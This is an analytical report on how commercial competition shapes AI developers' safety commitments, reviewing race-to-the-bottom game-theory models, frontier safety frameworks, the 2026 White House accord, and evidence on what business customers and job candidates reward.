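# Commercial competition and the convergence of AI developers' safety commitments

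## What AI developers promise and how their promises can converge

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and sells access to them. The best known in late 2026 are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. All of them publish safety commitments, which are public or contractual statements of what the company will or will not do to limit harm from its AI. Much of this text is similar across companies, and competition could cause this in two opposite ways. A company may match a rival's stronger promise to avoid losing customers, or it may drop a promise that its rivals never made. Companies may also agree with each other on what to promise, and some such agreements break antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

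### Four kinds of commitment

A disclaimer is a statement, in a contract or in a model's answer, that the output may be wrong or that the user should not rely on it. In its *Terms of Use* (2026) for individual users, OpenAI warns that output "may not always be accurate", provides the service "as is" and says that any use of the output is at the user's own risk. The terms also limit OpenAI's liability to what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and someone on a free plan $100. Disputes go to a private arbitrator unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account, and users may not bring class actions.

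This commitment is odd because most of it binds the user, and OpenAI can hardly break it. Its practical effect depends on whether an arbitrator or a court upholds the cap, and OpenAI concedes that some countries and states do not allow such limits. OpenAI does at least warn users, sometimes pointedly. In its *Service Terms*, it tells users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify the product's information and to exercise independent professional judgment about patients.

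A usage policy sets out what a developer's customers may do with its models. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers may not use Claude to design weapons, write malware or track people without their consent, and anyone who uses it to produce medical or legal advice for an individual must have a qualified person review the advice first. Anthropic enforces these rules itself and may warn a customer, throttle the customer's access or end it. Anthropic faces no comparable penalty if it loosens the rules. The company expects to update the policy as technology and risks change, and it may tailor the restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. An outsider harmed by a customer's use of Claude is not a party to the policy and would have to sue on other grounds.

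A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing its strongest models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and for acting on the results. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The developer writes the plan, largely judges for itself whether it has followed it, and can rewrite it. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework in its index *Published company policies*, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4. Four of the nine date from February to May 2026, though the count alone does not show whether the revisions made the policy stricter or laxer. A company that breaks its framework risks damaging its reputation and losing the trust of its staff, but it risks a legal penalty only where a law requires the framework or punishes misleading statements to the public.

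In a joint pledge, several developers sign one text, often with a government. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The consequences of breaking such a pledge are mostly political.

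### Who competes, and for what

The best-measured competition is for enterprise customers, organisations that buy AI under contract for their own work or products. Anthropic earned around 80 per cent of its revenue from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* (June 2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that AI adoption among businesses jumped after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and has risen steadily since.

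The most detailed figures come from Ramp, a company that handles business spending and can see what its American customers pay for. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that 56.8 per cent of them paid for some AI product in October 2026. Of all Ramp's customers, 44.8 per cent paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, and 6.3 per cent, up 2.2 points in a month, paid Musk's company, which appears in the data as SpaceXAI. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, but the first three percentages imply that at least 28.6 per cent of them paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. A buyer with accounts at both can move its spending quickly if it dislikes one supplier's terms.

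In the same data, Kharazian attributes 80 per cent of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to 1 per cent of businesses, largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If customers' wishes shape safety commitments at all, this small group's wishes probably matter most. Price matters too, and the average price of a million tokens, the units of text by which developers bill, fell 21 per cent in one month.

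Consumer subscriptions are different because individuals must accept standard terms. But they can leave easily; OpenAI, for example, lets subscribers cancel at any time. Success with consumers also helps developers win business customers. Kharazian credits part of SpaceXAI's rise among businesses to a popular consumer agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user.

Anthropic's usage policy has led to a dispute with the US government. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused a demand to allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic has since warned investors that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases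 or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Developers need investors and staff before they can sell anything. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is far less than the company's commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI competed to list first partly because the earlier company stood to gain an edge in securing chips, data centres and talent, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026).

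Investors may not want the same commitments as customers. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that the law requires it to balance their financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. This requirement allows its managers to spend money on safety but doesn't specify how much.

### Wording, level and conduct

Suppose two developers both publish the sentence "We test our models for severe risks before release." Their wording is identical, but the level of protection, meaning how much safety the commitment obliges each company to deliver, may differ. It depends on which risks count as severe, what test result would stop a release, and who may grant an exception, all of which the sentence leaves open. One developer may set strict rules for these in an annex while the other leaves them to the chief executive. Even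 if the annexes match too, the companies' conduct, meaning what they actually do, can differ. One team may test for three months and the other for a weekend, and both would be keeping the commitment.

OpenAI's terms of use are a mild example of how the same wording can have different legal effects. The company has separate terms for European users, but the sentence disclaiming responsibility for third-party services in its *Europe Terms of Use* is identical to the one in its US terms. Such a sentence can take effect only as far as local law allows, so a user in one country may keep a claim that a user in another has given up.

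Usage policies leave a similar gap between text and conduct. Anthropic writes that it "may" warn, throttle or suspend a customer, so a rival could copy the entire policy without ever suspending anyone. Developers that sign a joint pledge all agree to the same wording, so the number of signatures doesn't show how strictly each developer interprets it.

Comparing developers' wording, the level of protection they promise, and their conduct requires different evidence for each. A computer can compare wording in seconds. To compare levels of protection, someone has to score the documents against a fixed list of protections, and two careful scorers may disagree. Evidence of conduct comes from audits, test records, incident reports and suspended accounts, most of which the companies keep private. Wording is the easiest of the three to measure but the least informative, and a finding that developers'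 policies "look the same" usually concerns wording.

### Upward and minimal convergence

Any of these converges when the differences between companies shrink. In upward convergence, weaker developers move towards stronger ones. In minimal convergence, commitments become alike at a low level, either because stronger developers weaken theirs or because all developers adopt the least demanding text. The table shows the level of protection at three invented firms on a scale from 0 to 10.

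| | Before | After upward convergence | After minimal convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Firm B | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Firm C | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The gap falls from 6 points to 1 in both cases, so measuring only similarity would not distinguish them. The average does distinguish them here, but it can also mislead. If a fourth firm with a score of 0 had joined the original three, the average would have dropped from 5 to 3.75 even though no firm had weakened its promises. Tracking when each firm's score changes is safer.

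Actual cases will be messier than the table. Firm A might drop to 6 while Firm C rises to 5, which narrows the gap without fitting either definition. Any fixed scale is also difficult to apply because models grow more capable. A promise that sufficed in 2023 may protect people much less in 2026, so a developer can fall behind without changing the text of its promise.

### Other reasons for similarity

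Even a clear rise or fall could be caused by law rather than competition, because companies under the same statute will tend to publish whatever it requires. If so, the texts would change around the date the law takes effect and differ where it does not apply.

Imitation is harder to separate from competition. A lawyer who drafts a policy for a new company will look at existing ones, because copying takes little effort and a familiar clause feels safe. If that is the whole explanation, companies should copy odd phrases along with useful ones, and companies that share no customers should copy each other as readily as close rivals do. But when a company copies a stronger promise to keep a customer, competition is producing convergence through imitation.

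Shared advisers could make developers' documents alike even if no developer read a rival's. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* offers companies help with writing their own frameworks, along with example drafts that METR calls illustrative only. The same page links to a list of framework components from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It also records that various developers agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Given this background, the twelve companies' frameworks that METR had indexed by December 2025 are not twelve independent decisions. METR also named six signatories that had published none.

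The last rival explanation is shared science. Developers may write similar things because similar things are true of their models. OpenAI says output may be inaccurate because of "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", and any honest developer of such models would need a similar warning, even without competitors. Companies may also adopt similar tests in response to the same research. If new research shows that models can help an attacker break into computer networks, several companies may add a test for it within months. If the research is the cause, we would expect the change to come after it and to appear also in the work of government institutes that have no products to sell.

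### What competition would look like in the evidence

If competition strengthens developers' safety commitments, one developer should strengthen a promise first, customers or job candidates should respond, and rivals for those same people should then follow. Improvements should appear first where buyers can check them. Conduct should improve along with the text, since a customer that audits its supplier will notice if it does not. OpenAI has separate business terms for enterprises and developers, which readers can compare with its terms for individuals. If buyers who can bargain get more protection than individuals who use the same models, customer pressure is a likely cause.

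If competition weakens safety commitments, we would expect developers to relax theirs soon after a rival pulls ahead or releases a product without some safeguard, and they may name the rival as the reason. We would also expect testing times to shrink when the race is close, and a company that keeps a strict rule to lose business to companies that drop theirs. Anthropic's loss of federal work partly fits this last prediction, but confirming the rest would require evidence that its competitors accepted terms they would otherwise have refused.

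Both patterns could hold at once, for different harms. A hospital that buys a chatbot cares about wrong answers and leaked records because it would bear much of the cost. It has far less reason to pay for safeguards against another customer designing a pathogen, because that harm would be an externality, falling on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Competition for the hospital's contract could therefore strengthen a developer's promises about accuracy and privacy while its promises about catastrophe weaken. A single score for each company, as in the table, would hide this difference.

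## How racing for the lead affects spending on safety

Since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, researchers have argued that competition could make AI developers cut safety. They have mostly used small mathematical models, which specify who the players are, what each can choose and what each stands to gain. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. If the players end up less safe than they would have jointly chosen to be, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safety because its rivals might. The models give different results on important questions, including whether extra rivals make the race more dangerous, mostly because their assumptions differ.

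### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

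A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but for companies it is easier to read as the share of the prize a firm loses by coming second. At e = 0 a company doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by D. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can accept defeat, in which case the leader's AI is safe with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e when it is, for an expected payoff of s(1 − e). Or the follower can overtake. To make up the gap it must set its own safety just below s − D, and since it gets 1 whenever its AI is safe, it expects almost exactly s − D. It will stay behind as long as

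s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater. If it chose a higher level, the follower would do better by overtaking. The leader has no reason to choose a lower level, because it is already winning and extra safety only raises its chance of a good outcome.

Suppose the lead, D, is 0.2. If the penalty for losing, e, is 1, the leader can choose safety of up to 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader chose 0.3, the follower could win with safety just under 0.1, which would give it a nearly one in ten chance of success, whereas it gets nothing from losing. If e is 0.5, the leader can choose safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The follower then expects 0.2 whether it stays behind (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2), so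 it has no reason to speed up. Halving the penalty for losing therefore doubles the safety the leader can choose, and doubling the lead would do the same. The follower's ability to overtake limits how careful the leader can be, even though the follower loses in each of these cases.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. Each team now draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill affects the race more than risk-taking does.

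If a team doesn't know even its own capability, a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against this, the cut makes its AI more dangerous in the one case in n (where n is the number of teams) in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), again with a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x/(en − e + 1). Setting µ = 2 and e = 1 in their formulas gives these average chances of disaster:

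| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a two-team race, more information usually makes the race more dangerous. If capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever it sees a rival close behind. If each team knows only its own capability, only a weak team takes large risks, and a weak team seldom wins. Public information can be safer than private information when losing does a team little harm and skill has little effect on who wins. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

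A more recent model gives a reason to want openness. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can see what the other is doing and change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and both firms are in danger whenever the more capable one is ahead of it. When that danger is low, both race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research. In between, either behaviour can be an equilibrium.

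Suppose the two firms' profits would grow by 6 per cent a year if both developed AI at full speed, but safety research moves only half as fast as they can. Slowing to the pace of safety research would reduce their profit growth by 3 percentage points a year, so they would be jointly better off slowing down if racing carried a steady risk of disaster above about 3 per cent a year. Even above that level of risk, they may race, because each is responding to what it expects the other to do.

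In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm that can keep new capabilities to itself for some time before deploying them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to deter each other. Real developers release models and rewrite their policies every few months, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting, so the case for hiding progress from rivals looks weak.

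### Releasing first or letting a rival go first

A company can also spend less on safety by releasing a product before it has finished testing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice with two identical firms over two periods. Each firm's product may be unsafe. A firm can release its product in the first period, which reveals whether it is safe, or use that period to run tests that may catch an unsafe product. It can withdraw a product that proves unsafe. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later.

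The paper compares what the firms do with what would maximise their combined profit. The table uses the paper's formulas to work through two cases. In both, the technology has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, and a firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses 1 from an unsafe one. The two firms' technologies are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The figures show one firm's expected profit over the two periods.

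| First-period choices | First mover keeps 80% of the market; tests catch every unsafe system | First mover keeps 52%; tests catch 85% of unsafe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| It releases, rival waits | 0.260 | 0.134 |
| It waits, rival releases | 0.090 | 0.216 |
| Both wait | 0.225 | 0.149 |

With an 80 per cent share at stake, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 0.175 rather than 0.090 if the rival also releases early, and 0.260 rather than 0.225 if the rival waits. Both firms therefore release early and get 0.175 each, although they would each have got 0.225 if both had waited. This is the first-mover result, and perfect tests do not prevent it because neither firm waits to use them.

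In the right-hand column, waiting is always the better choice, for the opposite reason. The first mover's advantage is tiny, and because the technologies are alike, a firm can learn exactly how safe its own is just by watching a rival's release. Each firm wants the other to release first, so neither does, and both earn 0.149 when they could have earned 0.175.

Choi and colleagues call this outcome, in which two companies each wait for the other, "insufficient entry", but entry is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' combined profit. They also show that if a catastrophe would harm society enough, and the two periods carry similar weight, society is best off when nobody releases early.

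Similar technology strengthens both tendencies, which is a concern for an industry whose main products rest on much the same methods. In the left-hand case, a firm that releases early alone loses 0.10 on average in the first period (a 45 per cent chance of earning 1, less a 55 per cent chance of losing 1). It is rewarded later only if its rival's product is also safe, since otherwise there is no competitor to keep out. If the technologies are identical, both are safe 45 per cent of the time, and the expected reward, with 30 points of extra market share, is 0.135, which exceeds the loss. If the technologies were unrelated, both would be safe only about 20 per cent of the time, and the expected reward would fall to 0.061. A firm would then release early only if it expected its rival to, because two firms that release together split the market and lose only 0.05 each in the first period. The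 paper calls this a race driven by fear of missing out.

### Adding rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They assume that speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, safety spending lowers the chance that the AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

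When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend less on safety and more on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an interview about the paper with UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

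Extra resources always bring AGI forward, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, they can also make AGI safer, because developers have room to spend on safety as well as speed, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. Limiting developers' access to chips could therefore make AGI less safe if only a few developers are left.

Polborn, one of the three, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict their own technology, with looser restrictions making them stronger competitors. The risk of catastrophe depends entirely on the least restrained player. A single developer would be fairly careful, and a second makes the situation dangerous, but further players reduce the recklessness.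 The gain from loosening restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This fraction falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. The result holds as long as players value winning much less than they fear catastrophe.

Polborn's model also produces an extreme form of minimal convergence, in which all players adopt identical restrictions in equilibrium, even if some are far more worried about catastrophe than others. A player that is stricter than its least restrained rival faces the same risk of catastrophe as everyone else but has a lower chance of winning, so it gains by loosening its rules. The preferences of the most reckless player determine which levels of restriction are possible. If AI developers were in this position, their safety frameworks would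 come to resemble that of the least cautious company.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that the effect of racing on safety spending depends heavily on how that spending is measured. In Gan's model, labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan fixes safety at 5 per cent of computing power, but it shrinks relative to capability research as the number of labs grows. Each lab puts 11 per cent of its computing power into capability research when there are two labs, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four. The modelled chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent.

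Those figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger by itself if everyone keeps the same pace. If each new lab instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. More developers therefore mean more risk in both Gan's model and the Chicago one. Polborn's earlier result differs because it rests on the assumption that the least restrained player alone determines the danger.

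### When a promise to go slower pays

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list commitment devices, which are ways for a firm to bind itself, among the measures that can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously should cause its competitors to slow down too, and everyone may end up better off in the safer race. The firm itself benefits when it gains more from its rivals' added caution than it loses by lowering its own chance of winning.

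It is less certain whether rivals would in fact slow down. In Gan's model, when one lab slows slightly, the others follow only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whoever wins, where N is the number of labs. Below that threshold, they speed up. The threshold is zero for two labs, so any prize is large enough, but it rises to 3 for three labs and 8 for four.

When one lab makes a larger cut to its capability research, its rivals cut theirs by less. In Gan's model, three racing labs each spend half of their computing power on capability research. If they agreed on a common pace, each would cut that share to 0.06 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent. If only one lab made that cut, the other two would reduce their share to 35 per cent and the risk would fall to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement from an agreement.

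In Gan's model, the labs do best as a group at a slow pace, but each would then gain by speeding up again, so a promise to stay slow has little credibility if a lab can quietly drop it. By this standard, a frontier safety framework that the developer can rewrite at will is a weak promise. Promises that depend on rivals' conduct are one attempt to solve this problem.

A promise to spend more on safety reduces risk much less if labs don't also limit their speed. When every lab in Gan's model raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the racing labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which is all they have left. The risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent, whereas with the same safety spending and a common pace it would be 4 per cent. Making safety research more productive also leads labs to race faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit.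 A customer or regulator that looked only at safety budgets would miss this effect. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord, which provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

### The value of winning and the cost of harm

The most consistent result across these models is that a race becomes more dangerous as coming first becomes more valuable. In Armstrong's model, the level of safety the leader can maintain is inversely proportional to e, the harm from losing. Choi and colleagues find a race to the bottom more likely as the first mover's market share grows. Polborn shows that if a technical advantage is decisive enough, every player drops all restrictions, even when winning is worth very little to each of them compared with surviving. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on a lab's odds of winning reduces capability research from 50 to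 8 per cent of computing power and the risk from 75 to 49 per cent.

Who suffers from a catastrophe matters just as much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a disaster which strikes everyone has no deterrent effect, however large it is. Suppose that a rival is certain to release a dangerous system if a company does not, that the release carries a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which every player loses 1,000, and that being first is worth 50 if there is no catastrophe. The company expects −55 from going first (45 from the prize, less 100 from the catastrophe) and −100 from holding back. Going first is therefore better by 45, and the difference would be the same if every player lost a million.

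The arithmetic is right only if the rival would go ahead regardless, with the same risk of catastrophe. If holding back makes a catastrophe less likely, its size matters again. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high enough risk ends the race because, in their model, a leader that pauses lowers the danger to both firms.

Gan separates the effect of competing for the prize from the effect of each lab ignoring part of the harm it causes. He asks how much an extra month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it, on a scale where 0.01 is roughly a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three labs under a common rule require a reduction of 0.0025, which reflects only their impatience for the profits. A racing lab requires 0.083, about 33 times as much. Of this, 0.005 arises because the lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 because it hopes to beat the others.

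That overstates the contest's role, because the two forces multiply each other's effects. The contest's share of the extra risk from racing also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Averaged over the two possible orders of removing the forces, that share is 65 per cent if full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 44 per cent if the chance is 25 per cent. Gan counts only the labs' own losses. Harm to the public would add to these, and a racing lab in the model has no reason to consider it.

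Liability can make a company consider the harm its release might cause. Choi and colleagues calculate that a single firm with no competitors would release at the best time for society if, after a catastrophe, it had to pay the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the number of dollars consumers gain for each dollar of the firm's profit. If the harm is $100 million and C is 3, the firm should pay $25 million. Full liability would make it too cautious, because it doesn't receive the consumers' share of the benefits. With two firms, the right level of liability makes their joint interest match society's, but each can still gain by releasing before the other. Choi and colleagues therefore also suggest reducing first-mover advantages, for example through public support for models that anyone can download, and regulating releases directly where that fails.

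### What the models leave out

The numbers in these papers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent risk and the 18-month period of rapid progress from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces it. His results still suggest the direction in which a common rule or an extra lab would change the outcome.

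Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they treat their two firms as identical and leave out investment in safety. They note that real companies differ, and that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they were dissatisfied with OpenAI's handling of safety. They also quote the resignation letter that Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published in February 2026. In it, he described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". The letter is some evidence of pressure inside a company that presents itself as careful, but in the quoted passage Sharma does not attribute that pressure to competitors.

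The race models largely leave out customers. Armstrong's model has none, and Gan's excludes the income from serving them from what labs try to maximise. A race to the top, in which a company wins business by being safer, cannot happen under those assumptions, so its absence from the results is no evidence against it. The models also have little bearing on promises about accuracy or privacy, which protect the customers themselves.

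Applying the formula D/e to real developers would require knowing how far ahead the leader is (D) and how much a company loses by coming second (e). In today's business market, e may be well below 1, because many of the businesses in Ramp's spending data pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so second place is clearly worth having. But developers may believe that the race to much more powerful AI will have a single winner, in which case they would behave as if e were close to 1, whatever their current sales.

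## What business customers and job candidates reward

Developers need buyers and researchers, who can refuse to buy from or work for a company they think is careless. The race models mostly omit these groups. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks buyers and researchers can push the whole industry towards stronger safety commitments, and he calls this a "race to the top".

### Amodei's account

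Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the race to the top as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using market-like forces to spread them. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes. Recruitment also puts pressure on them. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect.

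If a rival copies the practice, candidates no longer have that reason to prefer Anthropic, so the pressure lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps adding new practices. Amodei thinks the method works best for the leading company, and he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

The evidence from outside Anthropic is strongest for copying. Eleven other developers have published frontier safety frameworks since Anthropic published its own, as Amodei's account predicts, though Meta took 17 months. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR, before any company had adopted it, and the Seoul pledges gave developers another reason to publish. Rivalry with Anthropic can therefore explain only part of the spread.

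The evidence that recruits influence developers' safety practices is Amodei's own recollection. He names no practice, candidate or company, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. The candidates were also answering a request from their new chief executive, so they may have given safety too much credit. A developer could test the claim by recording why candidates decline its offers and whether its policies change afterwards. The effect of customers is easier to study because purchases involve contracts and researchers can survey the buyers.

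### From a buyer's worry to a contract term

Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant to read claims letters, and its security team fears that policyholders' medical details could leak. In a security questionnaire, the insurer asks each possible supplier where it would store the letters, which employees could read them, and whether it would train models on them. If a supplier answers that it does not train on customer data, the insurer's lawyers can write that promise into the contract, so that breaking it would be a breach of contract.

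The insurer can't check most of the answers itself, so it asks for certificates. SOC 2 is an independent accountant's report on how a company controls access to its systems and protects data. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over several months. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. To certify a company, an auditor checks that the company assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and reviews its own performance. A company can pass both without showing how often its assistant misreads a letter.

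The data-retention terms come next, and the supplier might agree to delete each letter after 30 days or to keep none. These terms reassure the buyer and protect policyholders, but they also leave the supplier with fewer records in which to spot a customer misusing the model, which can make it harder to protect everyone else.

Audit rights let the insurer check whether the supplier is keeping these promises, either by inspecting records or by receiving an outside auditor's findings. If the evidence is poor, the insurer can refuse to renew the contract, which costs the supplier future revenue and doesn't require a lawsuit.

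A supplier with thousands of business customers will not want a different data deletion schedule for each, so a term that enough of them request may end up in its standard contract. If an insurer asks three suppliers for the same term, all three have a reason to agree. Such requests can make suppliers' commitments converge upward, but only on matters that buyers think to ask about.

AI vendors often give weak answers to customers' questionnaires. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks AI vendors to complete. They scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. On training data, 22 forms received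 the lowest score. Vendors did much better at describing their product's purpose, where 16 forms received the top score.

The interviews help explain the pattern. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register, so many vendors saw the form as a chance to advertise and worried about telling competitors too much. Some buyers did not want technical detail either; one official cared only about how the product would solve the problem. The coalition mostly checked that the forms were complete. Agencies often relied on SOC 2 or ISO certificates instead, but Kuehnert and colleagues point out that no comparable certification existed for a model's behaviour or bias.

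Eight of the nine vendor representatives worked at companies with no more than 50 people, so the study is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google. A large buyer negotiating in private may also get franker answers than a city reading a public form. Still, most vendors said they would welcome more rigorous evaluation, partly because it would set good products apart. A careful supplier earns nothing extra if buyers can't tell it from a careless one with the same certificate.

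Developers that sell mainly to businesses also adapt what they mean by safety. The Canadian developer Cohere singles out two concerns in *Command A* (2025), its technical report on a model for business use: whether customers can adjust what the model refuses to do, and whether the model treats people differently according to their demographic group. Cohere tests the first with requests that the model should answer and requests that it should refuse, then averages the two scores, so needless refusals and dangerous answers both lower the result. Other customers want fewer restrictions on how they may use a model, as the US government did in its dispute with Anthropic.

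### How safety ranks against price and performance

A British government survey suggests that businesses often worry about AI but that these worries rarely decide whether they adopt it. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 for its *AI Adoption Research*. Asked what had kept them from adopting AI, 71 per cent said they had found no use for it and 60 per cent said they lacked the skills, while 23 per cent cited cost and 22 per cent cited ethical concerns.

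Of the businesses that named ethical concerns as an obstacle, 80 per cent called them significant, compared with 76 per cent of those that named cost. Multiplying these rates by the share of businesses that named each obstacle gives between 17 and 18 per cent of all businesses for both. The ethical concerns were often about job losses and the loss of human contact, which a developer's safety tests would do little to address.

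The researchers then interviewed 100 of the businesses at greater length. They commonly cited data security and accuracy as difficulties in using AI safely, yet most said their doubts had neither stopped nor delayed their use of it. Among the 700 surveyed businesses that already used AI, 84 per cent reported at least some human checking of its output. Such checking may reduce what they would pay a supplier for a more accurate model, although that model could also cut the cost of checking.

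DSIT asked businesses whether they would adopt AI, but not how they would choose between suppliers. The consultancy EY asked about suppliers in its survey of 1,590 businesses for *Reimagining Industry Futures 2026* (2026). Security came first among the attributes they wanted, and Quinn's *Vendor Security Now No. 1 Priority for Tech Buyers, Finds EY* reports that it outranked both cost and performance. But the survey covered technology and telecoms suppliers in general, and "security" meant cybersecurity, so the ranking doesn't show whether buyers consider other risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon.

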